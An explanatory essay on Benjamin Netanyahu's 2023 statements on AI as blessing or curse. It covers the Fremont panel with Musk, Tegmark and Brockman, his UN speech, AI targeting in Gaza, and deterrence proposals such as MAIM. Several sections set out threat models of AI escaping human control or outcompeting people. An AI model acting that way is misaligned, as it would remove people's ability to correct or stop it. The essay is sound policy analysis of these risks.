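# Benjamin Netanyahu on artificial intelligence as a blessing or a curse

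## Netanyahu and the two appearances of September 2023

Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister of Israel, spoke publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) twice in one week in September 2023. On 18 September he discussed it in a livestream from a Tesla factory in California, first with the businessman Elon Musk and then also with the AI researcher Max Tegmark and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On 22 September he devoted the last part of his address to the United Nations General Assembly to it. Both times he described AI as a choice between a blessing and a curse, a phrase he took from Moses' words to the Israelites in the Book of Deuteronomy. He counted longer lives and an end to scarcity among the blessings, and his list of dangers ran from lost jobs and manipulated elections to machines that control people.

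### Career and present office

Netanyahu is Israel's longest-serving prime minister. He held the post from 1996 to 1999 and from 2009 to 2021, and returned to it in December 2022. When he talks about AI, he draws on his own record. In the first livestream session, which the transcription company Rev published as *Elon Musk and Benjamin Netanyahu Talk AI and Anti-Semitism*, he said he had helped turn a semi-socialist economy into a free-market one. He said this was hard to do but easy to conceive, because Israel could copy countries that had already succeeded. By his account, Israel had no such model for cyber defence and worked out its policy as it went along. He also said he had spent a good part of his adult life trying to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, and he used nuclear weapons as a comparison when discussing how to control AI.

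As of 6 December 2026, Netanyahu is a caretaker prime minister. His bloc won 53 of the 120 Knesset seats in the election of 27 October, down from a peak of 68 in the previous parliament, according to PBS News' *Netanyahu’s party claims Israeli election 'stolen' as results show him losing majority* (2026). President Isaac Herzog then gave Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief, 28 days to form a government, as Ravid (2026) reported in *Netanyahu rival Eisenkot tapped to form Israeli government*. On 6 December, three hours before that mandate ran out, Eisenkot told Herzog that he would bring a minority government to a vote, in which he needs only more votes in favour than against, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel's Eisenkot says ready for minority government to oust Netanyahu* (2026). The Knesset speaker must first notify parliament and then schedule the sitting within seven days, as Globes'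 *Eisenkot tells President Herzog he has formed a gov’t* (2026) explained, and Netanyahu stays in office until the vote goes against him. A caretaker government has the same legal powers as any other but must exercise restraint, with security the clearest exception, according to Israeli researchers interviewed by Bayer (2026) in *Caretaker role could limit Netanyahu but not rule out war with Iran*. That restraint probably applies to long-term civilian policy, including AI.

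### The calls of June 2023

Netanyahu took up AI in public at least three months before the livestream, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He spoke by telephone with Musk on Sunday 4 June 2023 and the next day with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was visiting Israel and met President Herzog in person. Keller-Lynn reported in *Netanyahu speaks to visiting OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, discusses cooperation* that Netanyahu's office described the call with Altman in a short statement about opportunities and challenges.

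Netanyahu said more about the call with Musk. JNS's *Netanyahu speaks with Musk, Altman, drafting national AI policy* reproduced his statement, in which he spoke of the dawn of a new era for humanity and said that Israel had to formulate a national policy. He said he would convene teams within days to discuss the policy for both civilian and security purposes, and that Israel would become a global power in AI as it had in cyber. Al-Monitor's *Israel’s Netanyahu calls Elon Musk, Sam Altman, pledges national AI strategy* (2023) described this as a pledge of a national AI strategy.

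By Netanyahu's account, Musk told him on the telephone that governments need to understand both the opportunities and the dangers of AI, and that Israel could become a significant player in the field. Netanyahu's recorded reply, that he was certain this was true and that "we will do it", was about Israel's role. Musk publicly thanked him for addressing the dangers, writing "Thank you for recognizing concerns about safety of digital superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. Ben Rappaport quoted the exchange on the advocacy site United with Israel. The Netanyahu post he quoted praised Musk's genius and promised a strategy but did not mention danger. Al-Monitor did find a phrase about "the possibilities and the dangers posed by AI" in Netanyahu's posts that day. Netanyahu had therefore said very little publicly about the dangers when Musk thanked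 him, and he made a fuller statement only in September.

Netanyahu made the comparison with cyber again in a call with Musk in late December 2025, when he said that he meant to make Israel a global leader in AI, The Jerusalem Post reported. The comparison is a reasonable argument for that aim, since Israel's success in cyber is some evidence that a small country with many trained people can become a leading power in a new technology. But it doesn't show that a government can achieve his other aim of containing a technology whose worst outcome, by his own account, is that it ends up controlling people. He partly conceded this in Fremont, where he told Musk that Israel could improvise its cyber policy, but that with AI there was "really no one to look at", and so he had come to ask.

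### The livestream in Fremont

Netanyahu and his wife Sara met Musk at Tesla's plant in Fremont, and the two men talked briefly in private before going live on X (formerly Twitter), Musk's social media platform. *Netanyahu and Musk meet, hold live talk on X about artificial intelligence* (Berman, 2023) gives the date as Monday, 18 September. *Benjamin Netanyahu fears AI could ‘cannibalize’ more jobs than it creates* (Daniel, 2023), a later Fortune article, mistakenly puts the panel on Sunday. The Associated Press story that Fortune ran on the day of the event, *Elon Musk accuses George Soros of wanting ‘destruction of western civilization’* (2023), also gives Monday, with a start shortly before 9:30 in the morning. The AP reporter counted only 700 to 800 viewers and found the trip unusually centred on Musk, since visiting leaders normally also go to companies such as Apple, Google or Meta.

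Only Musk and Netanyahu took part in the first session, which lasted about 36 minutes. Musk opened by calling AI potentially the biggest threat to civilisation and asked whether computers or humans would be in charge once machines were far more intelligent than the smartest person. Netanyahu answered with his framing of AI as a blessing and a curse. He then called Musk the "unofficial president" of the United States and asked what he would do to get more of the blessing and less of the curse. Netanyahu spent much of the morning asking questions, but he also made his own proposals for controlling AI. Going by the time stamps in Rev's transcript, AI took up somewhat less than half of the session, antisemitism and free speech nearly eight minutes, and Israel's courts more than six.

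After a break, Tegmark and Brockman joined them for a panel of about 50 minutes, which Rev transcribed separately as *AI Safety Panel*. Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who does AI research. Nine years earlier, he and Musk had founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. In March 2023 the institute had published the pause letter, an open letter that asked for a six-month halt to training the most powerful AI systems. Brockman, who had co-founded OpenAI, had not signed the letter. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then the leading AI system. Musk warned about AI and wanted a regulator for it, but he had also just started his own AI company.

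The guests adopted the prime minister's vocabulary at once. Tegmark called it "spot on", Musk hoped for much more blessing than curse, and Brockman applied the phrase to the technology's gradual arrival. They disagreed about the pause and about how predictable AI would be. None of them argued that superintelligence was a distant or fanciful worry, though plenty of researchers at the time would have, so Netanyahu heard a fairly narrow range of opinion. He had come prepared, having read Tegmark's book about the long-term future of intelligence, and he recommended it on air and returned to its arguments several times. He also told the panel that his immediate problem was to form a national policy, which he intended to announce "in a few months".

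Both hosts had other reasons to want the event to go well. Musk was publicly quarrelling with the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil-rights organisation that accused him of letting antisemitism spread on X. The ADL's director said that Musk had amplified neo-Nazis and white supremacists by engaging with them. According to Fortune, Musk replied that the group was trying to kill the platform with false accusations and blamed it for a 60% fall in revenue, although analysts also pointed to his own erratic changes. He had threatened to sue, according to *Elon Musk to meet Benjamin Netanyahu amid increasing complaints* (Newman, 2023). The day before the livestream, he wrote that the organisation of George Soros, a Jewish financier and a frequent target of conspiracy theories, seemed to want the destruction of Western civilisation. In June, the Jewish news agency JTA had pointed out that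 Netanyahu's glowing account of a phone call with Musk left out Musk's earlier remarks about Soros, which the US antisemitism envoy had condemned.

On stage, Netanyahu was gentle with Musk, praising his commitment to free speech and saying he knew Musk opposed antisemitism. He urged him to find a balance within the limits of the First Amendment. His one practical suggestion was to stop large numbers of bots from amplifying one person's hateful messages. Musk agreed and said he planned to charge all X users a small monthly fee, because even a few dollars would make bots too expensive.

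Hundreds of thousands of Israelis had demonstrated over nine months against the judicial overhaul, the Netanyahu government's plan to curb the powers of the Supreme Court and change how Israel chooses its judges. Critics called it a power grab that would wreck the country's checks and balances, and leading figures in the technology industry warned that a weaker judiciary would drive investors away. Israeli tech workers living in the Bay Area planned a protest for the day of Netanyahu's visit, and demonstrators gathered outside the plant. Musk brought up the protests, saying that no interview he had ever done had drawn as much negative pushback from people at Tesla. Netanyahu replied that Israel's judges had taken over powers of the government and the parliament and faced no checks themselves. He said that he had rejected an early proposal to let a simple majority in parliament override the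 court, and that he now wanted only a minor correction, with as broad a consensus as he could get. When Musk accepted the answer, Netanyahu remarked that the subject was "easier than AI".

The people he needed for an Israeli AI industry were therefore among those protesting against him. Newman noted before the trip that Netanyahu had long presented himself as the leader who made Israel a technology hub, and had lately begun showcasing its potential in AI. A sceptic could see the whole event as an attempt to draw attention away from the protests. The timing cannot settle this, since the June calls also took place during the months of protest. But Netanyahu had also read Tegmark, and four days later he spoke to the General Assembly about machines that control humans. He needed to do neither if he wanted only a photograph with Musk.

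### The speech at the United Nations

The frame comes from Deuteronomy 11. Just before the Israelites enter the Promised Land, Moses sets before them a blessing if they obey God's commandments and a curse if they do not, and tells them to proclaim the blessing on Mount Gerizim and the curse on Mount Ebal. In *PM Netanyahu's Address to the UN General Assembly*, the official text of the speech, Netanyahu kept the two mountains and the choice and extended both from the people of Israel to all humanity. He left out the commandments, which told the Israelites what conduct would earn the blessing. Nobody has such a rule for AI, and much of what he had asked Musk in Fremont amounted to a request for one.

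Netanyahu applied the frame of blessing and curse to the Middle East before he applied it to AI. In the opening minutes, the blessing was a historic peace between Israel and Saudi Arabia, which he hoped to add to the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements with four Arab states. The curse was war and terrorism, and he called the rulers of Iran "nothing but a curse". He held up a map of the Middle East and drew a trade corridor across it with a red marker. He reminded the delegates that years before, at the same podium, he had used a red marker on a cartoon drawing of a bomb to show the danger of a nuclear Iran. After the passages on Saudi Arabia, the Palestinians and Iran, he said that a blessed or cursed future would "also depend" on how the world handled AI. He brought the subjects together at the close, with one sentence each on Iran, the new Middle East and AI.

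The part on AI takes up about 510 of some 2,650 words in the official text, or about a fifth. The passage on Iran's threats just before it has about 310. JTA's *Netanyahu touts prospects for an agreement with Saudi Arabia* reported that the part on AI filled the last six minutes of 25, nearer a quarter, and that it largely repeated what he had told Musk. The content is indeed similar, and some phrases are the same almost word for word. But in Fremont he was asking technologists for advice, while in New York he was telling the world's leading nations, "however competitive", that they had to deal with the dangers quickly and together. He did not mention the judicial overhaul, although its opponents had followed him to New York and demonstrated outside the United Nations that morning.

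Netanyahu's misreading of one word drew some attention away from the passage on AI. In the official text, Iran must face "a credible military threat". At the podium he said "nuclear" instead of "military", and his office soon explained that he had misread the line. Israel has never confirmed that it possesses nuclear weapons, so an apparent threat to use them was bigger news than a prime minister's thoughts on AI. JTA, however, left the slip out of its report and put AI directly under the headline.

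## The benefits and dangers he named

### The two lists

At the United Nations, Netanyahu gave the dangers first but spent more words on the benefits. He asked the delegates to imagine that AI would crack the genetic code, add decades to human life and reduce the effects of ageing. Doctors would tailor treatment to each patient's genes and prevent diseases long before they appeared, and robots would help care for the elderly. He also described personalised education, self-driving vehicles that end traffic jams, boundless clean energy, and farms and factories productive enough to end hunger. The result would be "the end of scarcity", a phrase he had credited to Musk in Fremont. He also spoke of settling space, and admitted that he sounded like a John Lennon song.

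He did not explain how AI would bring about most of these benefits, but he had done so for medicine two months earlier in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Benjamin Netanyahu*, he pointed out that Israel holds medical records for 98% of its population and proposed adding a genetic database to them, which could lead to new drugs and cures. The end of scarcity is harder to take literally. Even Musk, who was describing his best case, said on the panel that people would still treat some things as scarce, such as a particular artist's work.

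At the UN, Netanyahu listed the nearer dangers as the disruption of democracy, the manipulation of minds, the decimation of jobs, the spread of crime and the hacking of the systems that modern life depends on. He called AI-driven wars "even more disturbing", and beyond those he warned of machines that control humans. In Fremont he had left out hacking, and he brought up jobs only later that morning, on the panel.

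He never explained how AI would disrupt democracy or manipulate minds. He came closest when discussing the protests against his judicial overhaul. He told Fridman that people with big data and big money can feed others slogans and "get into people's minds", and in Rev's transcript of the talk with Musk he said that the same means are used to arrange demonstrations anywhere on the planet. The protests are a poor example of targeted manipulation, though the danger is real. The protesters had an obvious reason of their own to object to the overhaul, and Netanyahu offered no evidence that anyone had planted their objections.

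### A few years to adapt

Both lists assume that people will have to adapt to AI quickly. Netanyahu told the General Assembly that humanity took centuries to adapt to the agricultural revolution and decades to adapt to the industrial one, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. In Fremont he had called this lack of time the worst thing about the technology. He had also said that adapting to the industrial revolution took "maybe a century", so his figures are loose.

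The historical comparison does little to support the conclusion, because someone could accept both figures and still expect AI to take decades, as electricity did. Netanyahu's main reason is the speed of AI, which he had explained more clearly to Fridman. He said AI develops at a geometric rate, while most people, including politicians, think in linear steps and so are surprised when progress accelerates. His fellow panellists had some evidence for this. Tegmark recalled that a few years earlier many of his colleagues had dismissed OpenAI's plan to build AI that masters human language as science fiction, decades away. Brockman described an intern in 2016 who refused to join the company because its founders thought that within three years they could pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person. Brockman conceded that the intern was right about the three years, but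 progress was still much faster than most people had thought possible.

Governments have as long to adapt to AI as firms, schools and armies take to adopt it, and that can be much longer than the time between one model and the next. The premise that societies must adapt as fast as AI improves is therefore strongest for hacking and war, where a single determined user can do damage, and weaker for employment.

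In Rev's transcript of the panel, Netanyahu says that Tegmark's book raises the question of whether human or machine intelligence will spread into the cosmos. He calls this a big philosophical question and adds, "I'd like to think we have about six years for that." He then turns to "the other questions that I'm dealing with", beginning with the job market. Trazzi (2023), in *Israeli Prime Minister, Musk and Tegmark on AI Safety*, a forum post from the day of the livestream, took the remark out of context, reporting that Netanyahu thought "we roughly have 6 years before things change drastically".

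Netanyahu hoped to have six years before anyone needed to settle the fate of intelligence in the universe. He thought AI was already starting to change things drastically, so the six years were not an estimate of when that would begin. His remark suggests that he expected the philosophical question to become practical rather soon. Later in the panel, the others discussed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029, which was also six years away, and Musk called it almost exactly right. Netanyahu did not connect that forecast with his own remark about six years.

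### Loss of control and extinction

Netanyahu repeatedly raised the loss of control over AI, but he never said that he expected extinction. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Either could happen without the other, because machines could run the world and keep people alive, or people could destroy themselves with machines that obeyed every order.

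Netanyahu was careful even about whether AI would take control of humans. In July he raised the question himself, asking whether AI will "come to control us", and said he didn't know. He told Fridman that if AI does threaten to take control, that threat is probably the only chance of universal regulation, because no country will otherwise leave the race. He then put the matter aside, saying "I tend not to worry about things I don't control." At the UN he said that the perils of lost jobs and crime were "before us", while machine control "perhaps" loomed behind them and "could eventually" come about.

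On the panel, Tegmark said twice that humans might go extinct. Netanyahu replied that "the problem we have is not really extinction", but in the same sentence he asked Tegmark to elaborate on that danger, and a minute or so later he asked again why Tegmark thought humanity was at risk. He seems to have wanted to talk about a different problem, but also to hear Tegmark's argument that extinction was possible.

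Tegmark argued partly from natural history. When a smarter species appeared on Earth, it took control from the others, and the Neanderthals and the mammoths died out. A superintelligent AI would think so much faster than people that people would be like trees in a rainforest, confident that they could stop the loggers. Tegmark also described how people could lose control of the future through a series of voluntary steps, without any AI being hostile. Companies that replace workers with machines outcompete companies that do not, and armies that hand control to machines outcompete armies that do not. Eventually, countries that replace their prime ministers with AI might outcompete the rest.

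The comparison with Neanderthals shows that a large gap in intelligence is dangerous when the stronger side has other goals, but not that AI will have such goals. Tegmark accepted this when he said that people would have to be "so dumb" as to build such a thing. Tegmark's argument from competition is harder to answer, because it assumes only that rivals will keep competing. Netanyahu had made the same assumption in July, when he told Fridman that every country will want to keep its competitive advantage. After Tegmark's explanation, Netanyahu accurately restated the danger as machines that do not value human existence and "program us out". He neither accepted nor disputed it, and next asked who should set safety standards.

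Brockman doubted that the older scenarios were very useful guides. Neither Isaac Asimov in his fiction nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, had predicted GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. People once thought that a machine able to play chess would have solved human intelligence, but chess turned out to be the first thing machines mastered. In one well-known story, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns houses, factories and finally people into paperclips. Brockman said that this is "not the technology path we actually seem to be on", because language models grasp nuance and common sense, though they also make mistakes that no human would. This is a fair objection to the literal paperclip story. But a system can understand what people want without being disposed to do it, and Brockman's point does not address the argument from competition.

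Musk closed the panel with a hopeful analogy. The human cortex is much cleverer than the limbic system, the seat of basic drives, but spends its time trying to keep the limbic system happy, so a superintelligence might do the same for people. However, the cortex and limbic system evolved together in one body and die together, and a data centre has no such tie to its users.

### A life without toil

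Netanyahu worried less about extinction than about how people would define themselves if they survived with nothing to do. He told the panel that he was on the side of the human species, and cited a Jewish maxim that the poor of one's own town come before the poor of other towns. He recalled that in the Bible, people lived in a paradise where they only had to pick fruit, until the serpent spoiled it and God condemned them to toil. Since then, he said, individuals and nations have understood life as a struggle against nature, animals and one another, and AI could take that struggle away.

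Netanyahu had made the point more plainly to Fridman, saying that the first thing people ask a new acquaintance after the pleasantries is "what do you do?", and that it will be difficult to have no answer. Brockman agreed that people build their identity around work. Musk compared the best outcome to heaven, where nobody needs a job, any illness has a cure and death is "somewhat of a choice". Netanyahu asked him whether he really wanted such a world, and Musk admitted he might be a bit frustrated in it.

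The worry is easy to overstate. Many people live well without a profession, and Netanyahu supposed in July that people would turn to the arts, leisure and "self-searching". The worry is also hard to reconcile with his UN speech, in which he presented the end of scarcity as a blessing without telling the delegates that the same condition troubled him in Fremont. On the panel he only joked that he would "much rather have a boring heaven than an interesting hell".

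### Jobs and monopolies

Netanyahu's economic argument was the most developed of his warnings and the hardest for him to make, since it ran against the policies he had built his reputation on. He had always believed that open markets create more jobs than they destroy. He gave Fridman the example of the state telephone company, which warned that competition would ruin it. Its workforce fell from 13,000 to 7,000, but by his figures its new competitors created another 40,000 jobs. This no longer reassured him, because he thought AI would probably eliminate many more jobs than it created, although people assume it will add jobs overall, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

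Netanyahu said that the same technology also concentrates money and power in fewer and fewer hands, as trillion-dollar companies appear almost overnight. The investor Peter Thiel had told him that this is how business works, because success brings advantages of scale that lock out competitors. Netanyahu agreed, but said that the state has to stop the process at some point, though he had no rule for where. He told Fridman that the task was "not breaking up AT&T", since markets now overlap and large technology companies offer better services at falling prices. He also said that economic power over information becomes political power. Fridman hoped that small firms using open-source AI would limit the power of the largest companies. Netanyahu called the market the best regulator but was not sure that they would.

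From this he concluded that the state must provide for people who cannot find work. "We have to make sure that they have a living, a decent one", he told the panel, and he thought there would probably be enough money for it. But a government would have to raise that money by taxing the few people and firms that produce most of the value, and they will move to a neighbouring country if it doesn't tax them too. He raised this with Fridman as an international problem and had no answer to it. He extended the argument to countries. Earlier Israeli inventions, such as drip irrigation and the USB memory stick, had spread to everyone, he said, but AI needs data, computing power and talent that only a few countries have. He expected the growing gap between the haves and the have-nots to cause instability, but still wanted Israel to be among the top three countries in AI.

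Daniel found Netanyahu "a remarkably level-headed critic" on these points. In reply, Brockman said it was "far from obvious" that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, and compared the question to asking what would happen to hunter-gatherers' jobs after farming was invented. He mentioned universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. OpenAI had been studying the idea, and he said it might or might not work. Musk preferred the term "universal high income", saying that robots would make as much of everything as anyone wanted. Neither man explained how to tax mobile companies or when to break up a monopoly. Musk's answer also depends on the robots' owners sharing what the robots make, which is what Netanyahu was asking about.

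Fridman had said in July that he believed, "maybe naively", that AI would create more jobs than it took. Netanyahu told him to write that down, because they would be able to check in a few years. So far neither has clearly been proved right. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Goldman Sachs, according to a Fortune report of December 2026, counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, a small number for the American labour market over three and a half years. AI improved enormously in that time, so the modest effect supports the view that economies change more slowly than models do. But if Netanyahu turns out to be right, one would expect the effect to appear first in figures like those for young workers.

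### AI-driven wars and the targeting in Gaza

Netanyahu told the UN that AI-driven wars could reach "an unimaginable scale", and told Musk that they could become uncontrollable. But he did not oppose all military AI, and on the panel he counted it among Israel's advantages because the army moves fast and selects and trains much of the country's talent. Fifteen days after the UN speech, Hamas attacked Israel, and in the war that followed the Israeli army used AI in its targeting in Gaza.

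*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, reported that an AI system called Lavender had helped the army mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight and a permissive policy on casualties. The army had previously reserved assassination for senior Hamas operatives whom it had thoroughly assessed (Fortune, 2024). GZERO Media puts the number of potential targets at 37,000 and the known error rate at 10%, so about 3,700 people were wrongly marked if that rate held for the whole list. The magazine +972 also found that officers sometimes took only 20 seconds to review a target and that the review was often "a rubber stamp" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

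Legal critics have focused on the system's purpose. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who wrote that the point of such systems is "target expansion, not refinement". In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Kurz (2026) interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis concluding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law.

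The army rejects the charge, saying that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. It told CNN that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, and it rejects "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. The Washington Examiner's *Musk speaks with Netanyahu about transforming Israel into global AI leader* quotes an army statement to the Associated Press, which said that the tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy", and that they had often helped to minimise civilian casualties.

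Both sides agree that AI sped up the production of targets. They disagree about whether the people who approved the targets really checked them, and outsiders cannot settle that without the army's records. An officer's approval is weak evidence of a real check if the officer had only 20 seconds to give it. Netanyahu had asked the General Assembly to remember "the irreplaceable value of human intuition and wisdom", but on the critics' account, officers had hardly any time to use either.

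A later +972 article, Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), argues that AI generated targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. A summary of the article by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu, *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), relays an exchange from the first 48 hours of the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When Halevi answered that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly said that he did not care about targets and told him to flatten buildings with whatever he had. By the 35th day the army had announced 15,000 strikes, about twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

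+972's account of the closed meeting is second-hand and deserves some caution. If it is accurate, the demand for numbers came from Netanyahu, and the software helped the army meet it. At the UN he had warned of a different danger, that wars could escalate beyond anyone's control. In Gaza, on this account, leaders who were in control used AI to fight on a larger scale. That danger is closer to Tegmark's argument, in which an army hands decisions to machines to gain an edge.

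### Other leaders and the AI-risk forums

Netanyahu was one of many leaders who spoke about AI at the UN that week. A forum writer who collected their remarks placed Israel and the United Kingdom among the advocates of serious global action and Malta at the dismissive end. Diplo's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023), an overview produced partly with AI, instead lists Malta with Israel and the United Kingdom among the states that raised an existential threat. The forum writer's reading of Malta's speech is more accurate. Prime Minister Robert Abela said that technology can seem to be in charge, but he went on to complain of "deluded media headlines about the machines taking over".

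Pairing Netanyahu with the United Kingdom gives him somewhat too much credit. Oliver Dowden, the British deputy prime minister, quoted the experts' warning about extinction, named misalignment with human objectives as a main risk, and announced a summit on AI safety for November. Spain offered to host an international AI agency, and Antigua and Barbuda supported a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. Netanyahu called for joint action but didn't propose a treaty, agency or meeting. He was also not alone in his fears about work, since Italy's Giorgia Meloni warned that more and more people would no longer be needed and that wealth and power would be concentrated in a few hands.

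Writers concerned with AI risk were interested in the Fremont panel but not overjoyed. Trazzi thought that "nothing truly revolutionary was said", though the prime minister seemed to take the risk seriously. In the comments on the post, Chris Leong feared that Netanyahu's interest might do more harm than good, because he cared so much about competition, while safety required limiting the spread of powerful AI. Gerald Monroe replied that a small country with hostile neighbours has little choice but to acquire the next weapon. Leong doubted that having AI would protect a country from other countries' AI, and suspected that the technology favours the attacker. Another forum reader thought Netanyahu was just a politician worried about keeping power.

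The harshest comment came from Guy Raveh, an Israeli opponent of the judicial overhaul. He wrote that Netanyahu was known for words and actions that have nothing to do with each other, that his only existential threat was Iran, and that he had no problem with concentrated wealth. The last charge is too strong, since Netanyahu had pressed Fridman about monopolies two months before the panel, when no AI executive was present. Raveh also wrote that none of Netanyahu's governments had ever tried to deal with a catastrophic risk of this kind. His main point was that he did not expect the Israeli government "to move even a finger about it anytime soon".

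## How he proposed to keep AI under control

In the first Fremont session, Netanyahu outlined a plan to Musk in less than three minutes, according to Rev's transcript. Technologically strong countries with shared values would agree on rules for AI. Rival powers would hold back because they feared where an AI conflict would lead. Once both groups had settled their own conduct, they would police everyone else, from rogue states to individuals.

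### Like-minded states

Netanyahu thought the agreement among like-minded states would be "pretty easy". He modeled it on civil aviation, where governments already follow common rules, and pointed out that this cooperation extends beyond democracies. On the panel, he added that members would first have to decide which technologies not to share, for security reasons. Governments and industry would then quickly settle ethical standards and other regulations.

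The comparison with aviation makes the task look easier than it is. Airlines want to land in other countries, so their governments have a strong reason to accept common rules. A country that follows strict rules for AI gains no such access, and may fall behind one that ignores them. Aviation authorities also learned much of what they know from crashes. Musk made a similar point about safety regulators in general, saying they were often created only after many people had died. Nobody could learn that way from an AI accident that ended in a permanent loss of control.

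The agreement would also leave out China. Musk said Western leaders raised this objection more than any other when he talked to them about regulation. On a visit to China, he had told senior officials that a superintelligence could end up in charge of the country instead of the Communist Party. By his account, they saw merit in regulation and acted immediately. Netanyahu later praised this appeal to the Chinese leaders' interest in staying in power and said that talks with other powers should rest on self-interest.

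### Mutually assured chaos

Netanyahu compared restraint between rival powers on AI to nuclear deterrence. He credited 75 years of nuclear peace to mutually assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because each could destroy the other in reply, rather than to the treaties that people credit. He called the AI equivalent "mutually assured chaos". Without a code of conduct between the major powers, he said, one side would attack, the other would respond, and a runaway chain of events would cause so much disruption that everybody would lose. He hoped that this prospect would persuade the powers to restrain themselves.

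He was too quick to dismiss treaties. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which helped keep deterrence stable by limiting missile defences, since a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also made it harder for states without nuclear weapons to build them in secret. Netanyahu himself relied on an agreement four days later, when he demanded at the UN that the Western powers reimpose the sanctions they had promised if Iran broke the nuclear deal. The code of conduct he proposed between major powers would also be an agreement. In his plan, fear gives the powers a reason to agree, but controlling AI still depends largely on what they agree to.

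This fear deters an attacker only if the attacker expects the victim to know whom to hit. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI may make it impossible to identify an attacker with confidence, and that an aggressor who doesn't expect to get caught has little reason to hold back. This makes the chaos Netanyahu describes more likely, since a victim may retaliate against the wrong country, and it makes the prospect of that chaos a weaker deterrent.

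Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could cause a nuclear war nobody intended, by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. Threats do little to prevent an unintended war, but procedures might help. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes several expert proposals, including a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI and a requirement that humans control consequential cyberattacks. Either could go into the code of conduct that Netanyahu wanted but never spelled out.

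In *Did Benjamin Netanyahu turn AI into a nuclear weapon?*, Jaffe-Hoffman took Netanyahu's central message to be that AI, like any weapon, needs caution. That is a fair summary of his tone, but others can deter the use of a weapon by threatening its owner. If an AI system escapes its owner's control, retaliation punishes people who can no longer stop it, and the system may have nothing that others can threaten. Deterrence could still work earlier, on the government or company thinking of building the system.

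### Deterrence by sabotage

Eighteen months after Fremont, the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt and the data company founder Wang worked out a version of this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals might begin by secretly spoiling training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, destroy data centres.

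MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because the strike comes before the threat has fully developed, rather than in response to an attack. It covers loss of control as well as conquest, since a rival has reason to stop a reckless project whatever its builders intend. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compared it to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM therefore resembles Netanyahu's policy towards Iran more than the mutual destruction he cited to Musk.

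Critics doubt that the threat would work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of smarter-than-human AI, set out seven conditions for successful deterrence. A rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing a red line. The side making the threat must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly, and must have the means and the will to carry out the threat. The threatened damage must exceed what the rival stands to gain, and the rival must weigh losses against gains. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds the red lines unclear and the damage too small. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably hit only about 11% of those it could have reached, and developers whose training run is spoiled can go back to an earlier saved copy. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China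 often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued, but more slowly.

Netanyahu's version meets the same conditions less well. His only red line was that somebody "punches the other side", which is clear enough for a missile strike but much less clear for a stolen model or a campaign of fake accounts. He also didn't say what the response would be.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on both sides knowing that a first strike would not prevent retaliation, whereas under MAIM each side is constantly ready to strike first. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, so that no single moment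 would justify a war. He proposes instead a combination of promises not to attack, better intelligence, continued investment and, above all, a society that can withstand cyberattacks and other shocks.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued further against the scheme, doubting among other things that a victim could identify its attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who will carry it out. They added that most of the dangers the critics describe come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Both replies are reasonable. But according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), deterrence, though a promising alternative to a race, would probably slow progress only for a while and could escalate into war. A state also has to notice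 a project in time to sabotage it, and Netanyahu's third tier requires this too.

### Tracing dangerous AI

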